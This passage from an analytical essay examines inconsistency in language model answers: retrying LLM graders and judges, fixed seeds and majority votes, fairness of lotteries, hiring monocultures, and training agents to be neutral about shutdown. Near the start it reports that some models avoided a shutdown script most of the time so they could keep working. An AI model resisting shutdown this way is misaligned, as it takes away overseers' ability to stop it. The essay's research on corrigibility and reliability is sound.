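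The grid experiments also include a version of the small-improvement test. On one grid, DReST agents consistently preferred a long run with a coin worth 2 to a long run with a coin worth 1, but varied between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. On another, they varied between the worse long run and the same kind of short run. This pattern would rule out an exact tie if a single agent showed it, but Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid. The language models provide better evidence, because the same model varied its choice of length across prompts with different scores.

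### What the method costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. He compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, that in both cases they would rather not have paid their taxes, and that they therefore shouldn't pay. This ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, an agent that compares its options one length at a time ignores the fact that pressing the button gives it more time to collect coins. However many coins the button puts within reach, the agent still presses it only half the time, so there is no limit to how many it can miss. (As a share, the loss is limited. An agent that tosses a fair coin between two lengths gets at least half of what the better one offers.)

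Thornley had already answered a similar objection. If someone demands $10 to protect a parked car, the owner may prefer paying and finding the windscreen intact to keeping the money and finding it smashed. Because of that preference, the owner shouldn't reason about each outcome separately. A POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't overlooking anything it cares about when it considers each separately.

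This defends the agent's reasoning, but the user may still lose out, because they may care a great deal whether the agent runs long enough to finish the job. By refusing to make the sacrifice, the agent loses 0.4 points on average in the legal example and a third of the paperclips in Thornley's. The grid experiments probably exaggerate the loss, since an agent in the real world would not choose at random whether to keep working. On Thornley's account, it would pursue its goals roughly like a person who was certain they couldn't change their chances of dying. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out what an agent loses by choosing a short run, and they plan to test how well neutral agents perform overall.

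Thorstad also questions whether this downside is necessary. In one experiment, three of thirteen leading models avoided a shutdown script 88% to 95% of the time to keep solving maths problems. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated this behaviour in three leading models. This weakens the case for using DReST on current models. It does less to address Thornley's main concern, which is a future agent that understands the instruction but disobeys it because its goals are bad.

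### Does the argument apply to ordinary advice?

Thornley wants agents to be indifferent, in the everyday sense, to the length of their lives, however much they could achieve with more time. A travel adviser should not treat cities that way. If the trip to Lisbon becomes €500 cheaper, a model should probably start recommending it to a user on a tight budget. A model trained with DReST to vary between cities would instead learn to keep suggesting both equally often, because dividing by the best result for each option would remove the difference that the user needs to know about.

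DReST's training also doesn't depend on whether the options are on a par. Even if a user only wanted to avoid rain next week, it would train a model to vary its answer just as much between a city that will be dry and one that will be wet.

A closer parallel is an assistant that should plan the best possible trip to whichever of two cities the user chooses, without steering them towards either. Thornley notes that conditions like POST could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each context but not between contexts. The user would benefit from the assistant not trying to influence the choice of city, rather than from hearing "Lisbon" one day and "Barcelona" the next.

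## Can people exploit varying answers by asking again, and would fixed answers stop them?

If a model recommends Barcelona in 38% of its replies, a user who asks three times has about a three-in-four chance of getting that recommendation at least once. A user who keeps asking until Barcelona comes up misleads nobody else. Retrying does more harm when the user shows the favourable reply to someone who never sees the others, such as a teacher, an employer or the readers of a scientific journal.

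If each attempt is independent and gives the favourable verdict with probability *p*, the chance of getting it at least once in *k* attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance on one attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 55% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Retries also make a favourable verdict less informative. Suppose a model passes good essays 90% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. If every student gets one attempt, a good essay is three times as likely to pass as a weak one. If students can try five times and hand in the best result, nearly all good essays and 83% of weak ones pass, which makes a good essay only 1.2 times as likely to pass.

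The same applies to scores. When two OpenAI models repeatedly scored the same reply out of ten in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will be about 0.7 points above the average, and the best of 80 about 1.5 points above it.

### Essays and exams

*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 course at National Taiwan University with 1,028 students, in which GPT-4 graded six assignments. Students ran the grader themselves and chose which result to submit, so they could keep asking for a higher score. Their free quota allowed about 80 gradings over a two-week assignment. About 150 students pointed out that the same work could get different scores, and that someone could get a higher one just by running the grader again.

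Retries also had legitimate uses. Half of the students surveyed had seen the grader break the required format, which left them without a usable score, and about a fifth had received scores they considered too low. The teachers knew that students could exploit the randomness, but they did not want to handle complaints by hand in such a large course.

Newer models still vary when they grade. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) graded 23 students' machine-learning homework five times with each of four models. With GPT-4.1 at a low temperature, 65% of the students got the same total every time, and no total varied by more than one point. With GPT-5, which did not allow a temperature below 1, 13% got the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points.

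Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models grade data science projects against 26 criteria. When a model graded the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost four percentage points on average, and all three matched for only 12% of projects. On the same set of first drafts, the most generous model's average score was typically 28 points above the strictest model's. A student who could choose the grader would therefore gain far more than one who could only ask the same one to grade again.

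Small variations matter most near a grade boundary. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored 996 short answers three times each. Depending on the model, two runs gave exactly the same score between 36% and 72% of the time. Yet a standard reliability coefficient was above 0.93 for all three models. This coefficient compares the variation between runs with the differences between answers, so it can be high even if a student a fraction of a point below a pass could gain from having the same answer scored again.

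In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code graded 15 handwritten exam papers twice, a week apart, and none crossed a grade boundary. With only 15 papers, though, this is compatible with a true crossing rate of up to about 18%.

### Rankings of models and job applicants

Developers often use one language model to judge the work of others. A developer who can rerun the judge and publish the best result has the same advantage as the students. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, on average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair of replies differed from the majority verdict for that pair. By a rough calculation from its figures, a developer who ran the judge five times on 100 pairs and reported the best total would gain about four wins.

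The best current models also give inconsistent answers on difficult work. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two models each graded 52 AI-written research papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of the papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus was more consistent on individual criteria, but a paper had to meet every criterion at a given level to pass, so one changed rating could change the overall grade.

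Job applicants usually can't rerun an employer's software, but a recruiter with a favourite candidate can. The recruiter may not even need to rerun it, because *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the order of the résumés could change which one a model selected. Two of the models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The cutoff score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions also varied between models, from 53 to 73 out of 100. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés, so a recruiter can also help a favourite by choosing the model.

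### Research findings

Social scientists use language models to label large numbers of texts, for example by political position, and then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then tested 2,361 hypotheses. When there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases. When there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

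These figures measure what a dishonest researcher could do, but honest ones also risk reaching wrong conclusions. With the best models, a randomly chosen combination led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The risk was highest for results near the significance threshold.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents carry out nearly 5,000 complete analyses of three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. Agents whose analyses passed an automated validity check still often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, because they had included different variables and used different statistical methods.

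In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an analysis of this kind cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. If one analysis in ten supports the conclusion a researcher wants, finding one costs about $17 on average. Checking the finished report does little to prevent this. When Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the agents tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data. AI reviewers passed 86% of the reports. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, and for 31 of them most of the reviewers found no major error. The bias came largely from which analyses the agents explored and reported, and a reader can't see that from one competent analysis.

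### Seeds and stored answers

The simplest remedy is to make the model repeat its first answer. A company can fix the random seed and use batch-invariant inference, or store the first answer to each prompt and return it whenever that prompt is repeated. Five identical attempts then all get the same answer, so a student with a 30% chance of passing on one attempt still has a 30% chance with five.

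However, a reworded question is a new prompt, so it can get a different answer. If the answers to five rewordings were like five independent draws, the student's chance would return to 83%. In practice they are related, so the gain is usually smaller. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. But the verdicts that vary most when resampled are also the most likely to flip when the prompt is reworded, so storing an answer protects least in the cases where retries help most.

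Fixed answers can even help someone who tests their work in private. Suppose a student writes five versions of a weak essay, each with a 30% chance of passing, and tests them on a copy of the grader that uses the same seed. The student has an 83% chance of finding a version that passes, and that version will then certainly pass the official run. If the official run used a new seed, that version would still have only a 30% chance. The school could prevent this by choosing the seed after the deadline.

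Storing the first answer also preserves flukes. If a model gives a certain verdict 10% of the time, the company will store it 10% of the time, and the person it affects can't change it by asking again. Chiang and colleagues similarly decided against temperature zero because a student whose result came back in an unusable format would have got the same result on every attempt.

### Majority votes and averages

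A company can avoid most flukes by sampling many answers and returning the most common one. The next table shows the chance of at least one favourable verdict in five attempts, if each attempt is a fresh vote.

| Chance of a favourable answer in one sample | One sample per attempt | 21 samples per attempt | 1,001 samples per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 95% | 86% | under 1% |
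| 50% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Voting needs few samples when the model clearly favours one answer, but many when it favours one only slightly. If the model gives one answer 55% of the time, that answer wins about 68% of 21-sample votes and nearly all 1,001-sample votes. If the split is exactly even, either answer is equally likely to win, however many samples the company pays for. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 50 repeats were not enough for a 95% chance of reproducing the reference verdict on the pairs that varied most.

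Taking a majority vote over many samples also makes a weak preference look strong. If a model recommends Lisbon 55% of the time because Lisbon comes first in the list, a vote over 1,001 samples will recommend it almost every time. Adding samples reduces the randomness without correcting the effect of list order.

Averaging does the same for scores. If the reliability of a single score is *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* scores is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 plans for a space mission five times each. A single score had a reliability of 0.75 and the average of five had 0.94, as the formula predicts. Chiang and colleagues suggest that teachers run the grader several times themselves and use the average. Students who could choose between averages of five scores would still gain from retries, but less than half as much as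 with single scores.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could instead train a model to give the same answer to every version of a question, which would also stop people from getting a different answer by rewording it. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta tried a version of this in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025). Group relative policy optimization generates a group of replies, scores each one, and makes the model more likely to produce replies that score above the group's average. They put replies to two versions of a question in the same group. For example, one version of a request for advice on choosing a college ended with "I am a boy" and the other with "I am a girl".

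One part of the reward was higher when a reply had more entropy, which measures how varied the text's symbols are. The other part was higher when the replies to the two versions had similar entropy. After a small Llama model was trained with this reward, the difference in average entropy between replies to the male and female versions fell from 0.06 to zero for questions about jobs, and from 0.21 to 0.03 for questions about investments. Neither difference had been statistically significant before training.

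Answers with similar entropy can give different advice. "Choose Lisbon, not Barcelona" and "Choose Barcelona, not Lisbon" contain the same letters, so they have the same entropy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method makes recommendations more consistent.

A reward that compared the recommendations would come closer to the aim, but it could cause problems on open questions. Suppose the model chooses between two cities and earns a point whenever two replies name the same one. If it names Lisbon with probability *p*, its average reward is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is lowest, at 0.5, when the split is even, and it rises to 0.53 at 62 to 38 and to 1 when the model always names the same city. Training would therefore push a model that leans slightly towards Lisbon to recommend it every time, whether or not there is a good reason for the lean. DReST, which trains agents to vary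 the length of their runs, pushes in the opposite direction.

The model could also earn the full reward by always replying that neither city is better. But a reward for agreement doesn't favour this reply over always recommending Lisbon, so developers would have to reward it separately. Prabhune and colleagues accept that uniform answers are not always best, for example when a tutor adapts to each student. Their main examples of when consistency matters, such as warranty terms and company policies, involve questions that already have a settled answer.

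Training on comparisons can cause a similar problem. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate a single ranking from inconsistent comparisons, then train a model on new comparisons that fit the ranking. This makes sense when the inconsistencies are errors. But a strict ranking can't represent parity, so if Lisbon and Barcelona are on a par, this training would still teach the model that one is better.

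### Reporting ties and recording every attempt

A grader can remove much of the incentive to retry by reporting when a case is too close to call. Suppose it takes 21 samples, gives a verdict only if at least 16 agree, and otherwise sends the case to a person. An essay that each sample is equally likely to pass or fail then has a 1.3% chance of passing on each attempt. Over five attempts, its chance is 6.5%, compared with 97% if the grader used a single sample each time.

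This only moves the boundary. An essay that passes in about three-quarters of samples is now on the line between a pass and a referral, so its author could still gain by trying again. But the stakes are lower, because an essay that doesn't pass goes to a human reader instead of failing.

The count is a better basis for such referrals than the model's stated confidence, which can also change between runs. When Hajizada and colleagues asked models to label their confidence in each grade as low, medium or high, GPT-4.1's labels never changed, but 7.9% of GPT-5's did.

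Another remedy is to record every attempt and show the whole record to whoever relies on the result. They can then see, for example, that one attempt in five passed, and further attempts only make the estimate of the pass rate more accurate. For research done by AI agents, Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full range of results and the prompts they used.

Miao and colleagues propose summarising such a record with an m-value, the probability that an analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. If 20 of 1,000 recorded analyses find an effect at least that large, the m-value is 0.02. They applied this to an earlier study in which many human teams had analysed the same immigration data, and found that 13.5% of the teams' analyses were among the most extreme 5%. A low m-value means that most reasonable analyses would have found a less extreme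 result, but it doesn't prove that the analysis is wrong, since an unusual method may be the best one.

A record only works if the person who benefits can't leave anything out. A school can log every use of its own grader, but it can't see what a student does with another copy of the model. It can instead decide in advance which run will count. If the teacher runs the grader once after the deadline, the student's earlier attempts don't count, even if the grader's scores vary as much as before. Between 74% and 78% of the Taiwanese students found a score from the teacher acceptable if they could also use the grader for free. Most objected if they couldn't dispute the result. Baumann and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

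People gain from retries because they can pick one result and hide the rest. As with money pumps, variation alone doesn't cause the loss.

### Consistent but arbitrary verdicts

A model can be highly consistent for bad reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated its score more often than any other grader in Alexander's experiment, mostly because it gave so many projects 100%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts, but they favoured replies in one position. The favoured position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and 63% with Gemini, when it should have won half the time. Making these judges perfectly repeatable would help anyone who controlled the order.

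A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models that rated the same replies three times. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3%, yet Qwen agreed more closely with human raters.

The gap was much wider in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), where DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essays six times at temperature zero. Only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs, but the rankings from different runs had a correlation of about 0.85. Their correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1. Averaging all six runs would raise the first correlation to roughly 0.97 and the second to only about 0.11. Students could then gain little by asking for another mark, but their marks would still have little to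 do with how a human marker ranked their essays.

Before fixing an answer, a school or company can ask the model the question in several wordings, with the options in both orders, and compare some of the verdicts with human ones. If the verdict holds, fixing it stops retries and loses nothing. If it changes with the wording, the fixed answer depends on which wording someone used first, and people who know this can choose the wording that suits them.

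## Is it fairer to vary an arbitrary answer or to give everyone the same one?

If a model always gives the same answer, people can't retry until they get the verdict they want. People with the same case also get the same result, which many would consider fair in itself. Suppose Ana and Ben send a benefits office identical facts, and the rules leave open whether they qualify for a grant. The office's model approves Ana and refuses Ben. Ben has a complaint even if both decisions were defensible, because nothing about their cases explains the difference. Unpredictable decisions also make it hard to plan, since someone who can't tell whether the office will pay can't safely sign a lease.

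### The judge who tossed a coin

Courts treat deciding by chance as misconduct. In a Virginia family court, two parents could not agree on who should get the preferred part of a holiday visitation period, so the judge, James Shull, tossed a coin twice in the courtroom. He later said he had wanted to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves, and that neither had objected. In *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, Keenan (2007) objected on behalf of the state's supreme court that a coin toss suggests that courts decide serious matters "without regard to the evidence or applicable law". The court removed Shull from office.

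Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare language models to Shull, because chance affects how the models answer hard legal questions. But the court removed him for more than the coin toss. In another case, he had twice made a woman without a lawyer lower her trousers in the courtroom to show a wound, although he knew she had a history of self-harm. Keenan called this "even more egregious". The court's decision therefore establishes that deciding by coin toss is serious misconduct for a judge, but not that it is enough by itself to justify removal.

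Keenan's objection is weaker when a judge has weighed the evidence and found both verdicts defensible. A coin ignores the evidence in every case, including those where one parent has a much better argument. The models in the legal study at least weighed the arguments on each run. But Shull's method was more transparent, because he tossed his coin in front of the parents, so they knew what had decided the case. A model writes a reasoned judgement for whichever side wins, so the losing side can't tell that another run would have gone the other way.

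### A public rule or an unexplained draw

Shull could have settled the dispute with an arbitrary rule, such as giving one parent first choice in even years and the other in odd years. Both parents would know the rule in advance, could plan around it and could check that the court had followed it. Over two years, they would also be treated equally.

A draw can also be a public rule. A school can announce that it will settle ties by lot, explain what counts as a tie and hold the draw in front of the applicants. A model that always favours the party named first is consistent, but people can't plan around that pattern or object to it if they don't know about it. Fixing the random seed therefore provides only part of what people value in rules, and the office would also have to say what the rule is.

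A public rule that everyone in Ben's position qualifies, or that nobody does, would resolve his complaint. The office can adopt such a rule if it has enough money, but not if there is only one grant left.

### Equal claims to one thing

The philosopher John Broome has a theory of fairness for such cases. In his terms, a person has a claim to something if others owe it to them, rather than merely having some reason to provide it. For equal claims, Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces the theory to the single principle of treating them equally.

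Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but would waste it. Giving it to one of them outright would treat equal claims unequally. A lottery also leaves one patient without a kidney, but it gives both the same chance. Broome therefore regards a lottery as second best, fairer than choosing a patient outright but less fair than withholding the kidney. People should hold a lottery when the benefit outweighs the remaining unfairness. Piller gives the example of children who would rather lose a family outing than see a sibling win a draw for it. On Broome's theory, they are right that the result would be unfair, even if cancelling the outing makes nobody better off.

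This is why scarcity matters. If Ana and Ben can both have the grant, the office can treat them completely equally, and a lottery would introduce unfairness for no benefit. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues for far more lotteries but excludes criminal trials, because defendants do not compete with one another for acquittals and a court should judge each case separately.

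Claims are rarely exactly equal. Broome thinks that a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance, which suggests a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving after a kidney transplant and another has 49%, a weighted lottery gives them almost the same chance of the kidney. But if the figures are 99% and 1%, the second patient still wins one draw in a hundred. Following an objection by Brad Hooker, Jain and colleagues accept that this could be very unfair and suggest leaving the strongest and weakest claims out of the draw.

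Parity gives another reason to prefer lotteries to strict cutoffs. If two job applicants are on a par, an extra month of experience should not make one the better candidate, but an employer that ranks everyone by a single score would choose between them on the basis of that month.

### One tie-break for ten employers

An employer that breaks ties arbitrarily may not wrong anyone, because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. This reason doesn't hold when every employer uses the same tie-break, because the applicant will face it again elsewhere.

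Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to ten employers, each of which can interview ten of them. If all ten employers use the same model with the same fixed tie-break, the same ten people get every interview. If each employer independently picks its ten at random, each applicant has about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of getting no interviews.

| | One shared tie-break | Ten independent draws |
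|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no interview | 90 | about 35 |
| Applicants with exactly one | 0 | about 39 |
| Applicants with two or more | 10 | about 26 |
| Average interviews per applicant | 1 | 1 |

Independent draws spread the same number of interviews across more people, which helps because a first interview is usually worth more to someone than a tenth. Employers could do better still by coordinating so that each interviewed a different ten people and nobody missed out.

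Sampling from a language model at temperature 1 differs from drawing lots because the chances may be unequal. Suppose a model favours 20 of the applicants for no good reason, giving each of them a 40% chance of an interview at each employer and everyone else a 2.5% chance. Different employers then interview different people, but about 62 people still get no interviews. In *The equality of lotteries*, a defence of school lotteries, Saunders (2008) argues that an equal chance stands in for an equal claim, and that this can be a reason to prefer a deliberately constructed lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased. A model's sampling is a natural lottery in this sense.

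Not all employers use the same model, but different models often agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were unrelated, a fraction 0.75<sup>*n*</sup> of applicants would get no interview from *n* firms, or about 6% for ten firms. In the simulation, more applicants get no interview when the firms all use models from one company, or all use the latest models, than when each firm uses a random model.

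In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of invented job applicants in 76 occupations. They compared each model with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The rate at which the models collectively shut out applicants rose from 5.6% for the base versions to 17.3% for the trained ones. For the trained versions, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because the training made most of the models less favourable to older applicants.

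Some of this exclusion reflects relevant differences between applicants. The trained models were also better at matching applicants' skills and experience to the job, and models that identify the better applicant will agree more often. The case for varying decisions applies to the agreement that remains after accounting for those differences.

### Can shared advice also lower quality?

Firms that share an algorithm can exclude the same people without making better decisions overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can even make decisions worse overall when it is more accurate than each firm's own evaluator.

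Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates, one good and two equally poor. The firms choose in random order. A firm's own evaluator ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either doesn't rank the good candidate first, the order is otherwise random.

| What the firms use | Chance that one of them hires the good candidate |
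|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 85% |
| Each uses its own evaluator | 88% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its own evaluator | 91% |

When both firms use the algorithm, they find the good candidate only if it ranks that person first (70% of the time) or second (15%), for a total of 85%. If the firms rank candidates separately, the second has an independent chance to find the good candidate if the first misses them. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it.

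The loss in this example is small. For a more general version of the model, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms each choose the best advice for themselves, the candidates they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. The result requires each source of advice to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. It limits the loss in total quality, but not how often the same people miss out.

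These arguments about quality assume that one candidate is better and that a ranking can fail to show it. When candidates are exactly tied, there is no better one for a second opinion to identify, so the case for varying decisions depends on fairness alone.

### Randomising only near the cutoff

Jain and colleagues propose partial lotteries, which keep most of the accuracy of a ranking. For example, an agency could give half its places to the people with the strongest claims, then draw lots among people close to the cutoff for the rest.

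They also tested a lottery that uses disagreement between models to decide who enters. Using Swiss data on unemployed people, they trained 11 versions of a model on different samples to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year. A quarter of the people could get help. Anyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place. Those whom only some versions put there entered a lottery, weighted by how many versions had done so. With one type of model, the lottery allotted 32% of the places, and the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

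Like Wang's ensemble, this method treats disagreement between models as a sign that a case is open. But if the models all make the same mistake about someone, they will agree, and the method will leave that person out of the random draw.

### One adviser for millions of people

Broome's argument for lotteries does not apply to advice, because advice is not scarce. A model can tell both Ana and Ben that the same side of a moral dispute is right. Giving everyone the same answer is worrying for a different reason, which is the combined effect of those answers on opinion.

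Suppose a million people ask a model a question with two defensible answers, and 5% of them adopt whatever it recommends. If the model always gives the same answer, 50,000 people move to the same side. If it gives each answer half the time, about 25,000 move each way and the shifts cancel out. With a 62–38 split, the net shift is about 12,000.

There is good evidence that different models give similar answers, at least to harmless questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of 96 categories, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer often chose the same second one. For example, when they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated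 than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

The evidence on longer answers is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.

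Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to the same request will score as similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made replies more varied, but they do not dispute that some answers dominate. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river.

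Opinions matter more than metaphors or trees. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives write opinions on behalf of users deliberating about an issue. Using a wider range of models did not make the opinions more varied, and opinions based on longer user profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike. The study uses the same kind of similarity score, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection may apply to it too.

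Models do not agree on everything, as their verdicts on the Reddit disputes showed. But *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) warns that when several models do agree, users may mistake the agreement for independent opinions that confirm one another.

Even advice to draw lots can lead everyone to apply the same moral view. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested mostly favoured choosing at random between the two kidney patients, but they also agreed that it is unfair to allocate kidneys by patients' habits. Letting the models reason first did not bring their choices closer to most people's. Hospitals that all followed this advice would choose different patients, but they would share the same contested view about whether a patient's behaviour weakens their claim to a kidney.

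### Answering in proportion to people's views

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI that reflects a range of human values instead of a single set. Under one version, distributional pluralism, a model would give each answer about as often as people in a given population hold that view. If 62% of people favour one side of a dispute and 38% the other, the model would recommend each side in those proportions.

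This would preserve the balance of opinion across users, but each user would still receive a single verdict. In the example of a million people, 50,000 would change their minds because of a random draw that most of them didn't know about. Someone who hears the minority view can't tell that it is the minority view, or that the next person may hear the opposite.

The proportions also depend on whose views are counted, because the balance of opinion on a moral question can differ between countries. A popular view can also be unreasonable. If 38% of people believed something false, a model that matched its answers to public opinion would assert it 38% of the time. Developers would therefore have to decide which questions are open and which views are reasonable before matching answers to opinion.

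A model can avoid these problems by describing the main views, the reasons for each, and how widely people hold them. It can then give everyone the same answer without pushing them all toward one view. Developers' published policies tend to favor this approach. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should describe significant views fairly when a topic has several. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues.

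A balanced description still has to put one view first. If the model always uses the same order, the same view gets any advantage from coming first. Varying the order would spread that advantage across the views while still giving every user the same information.
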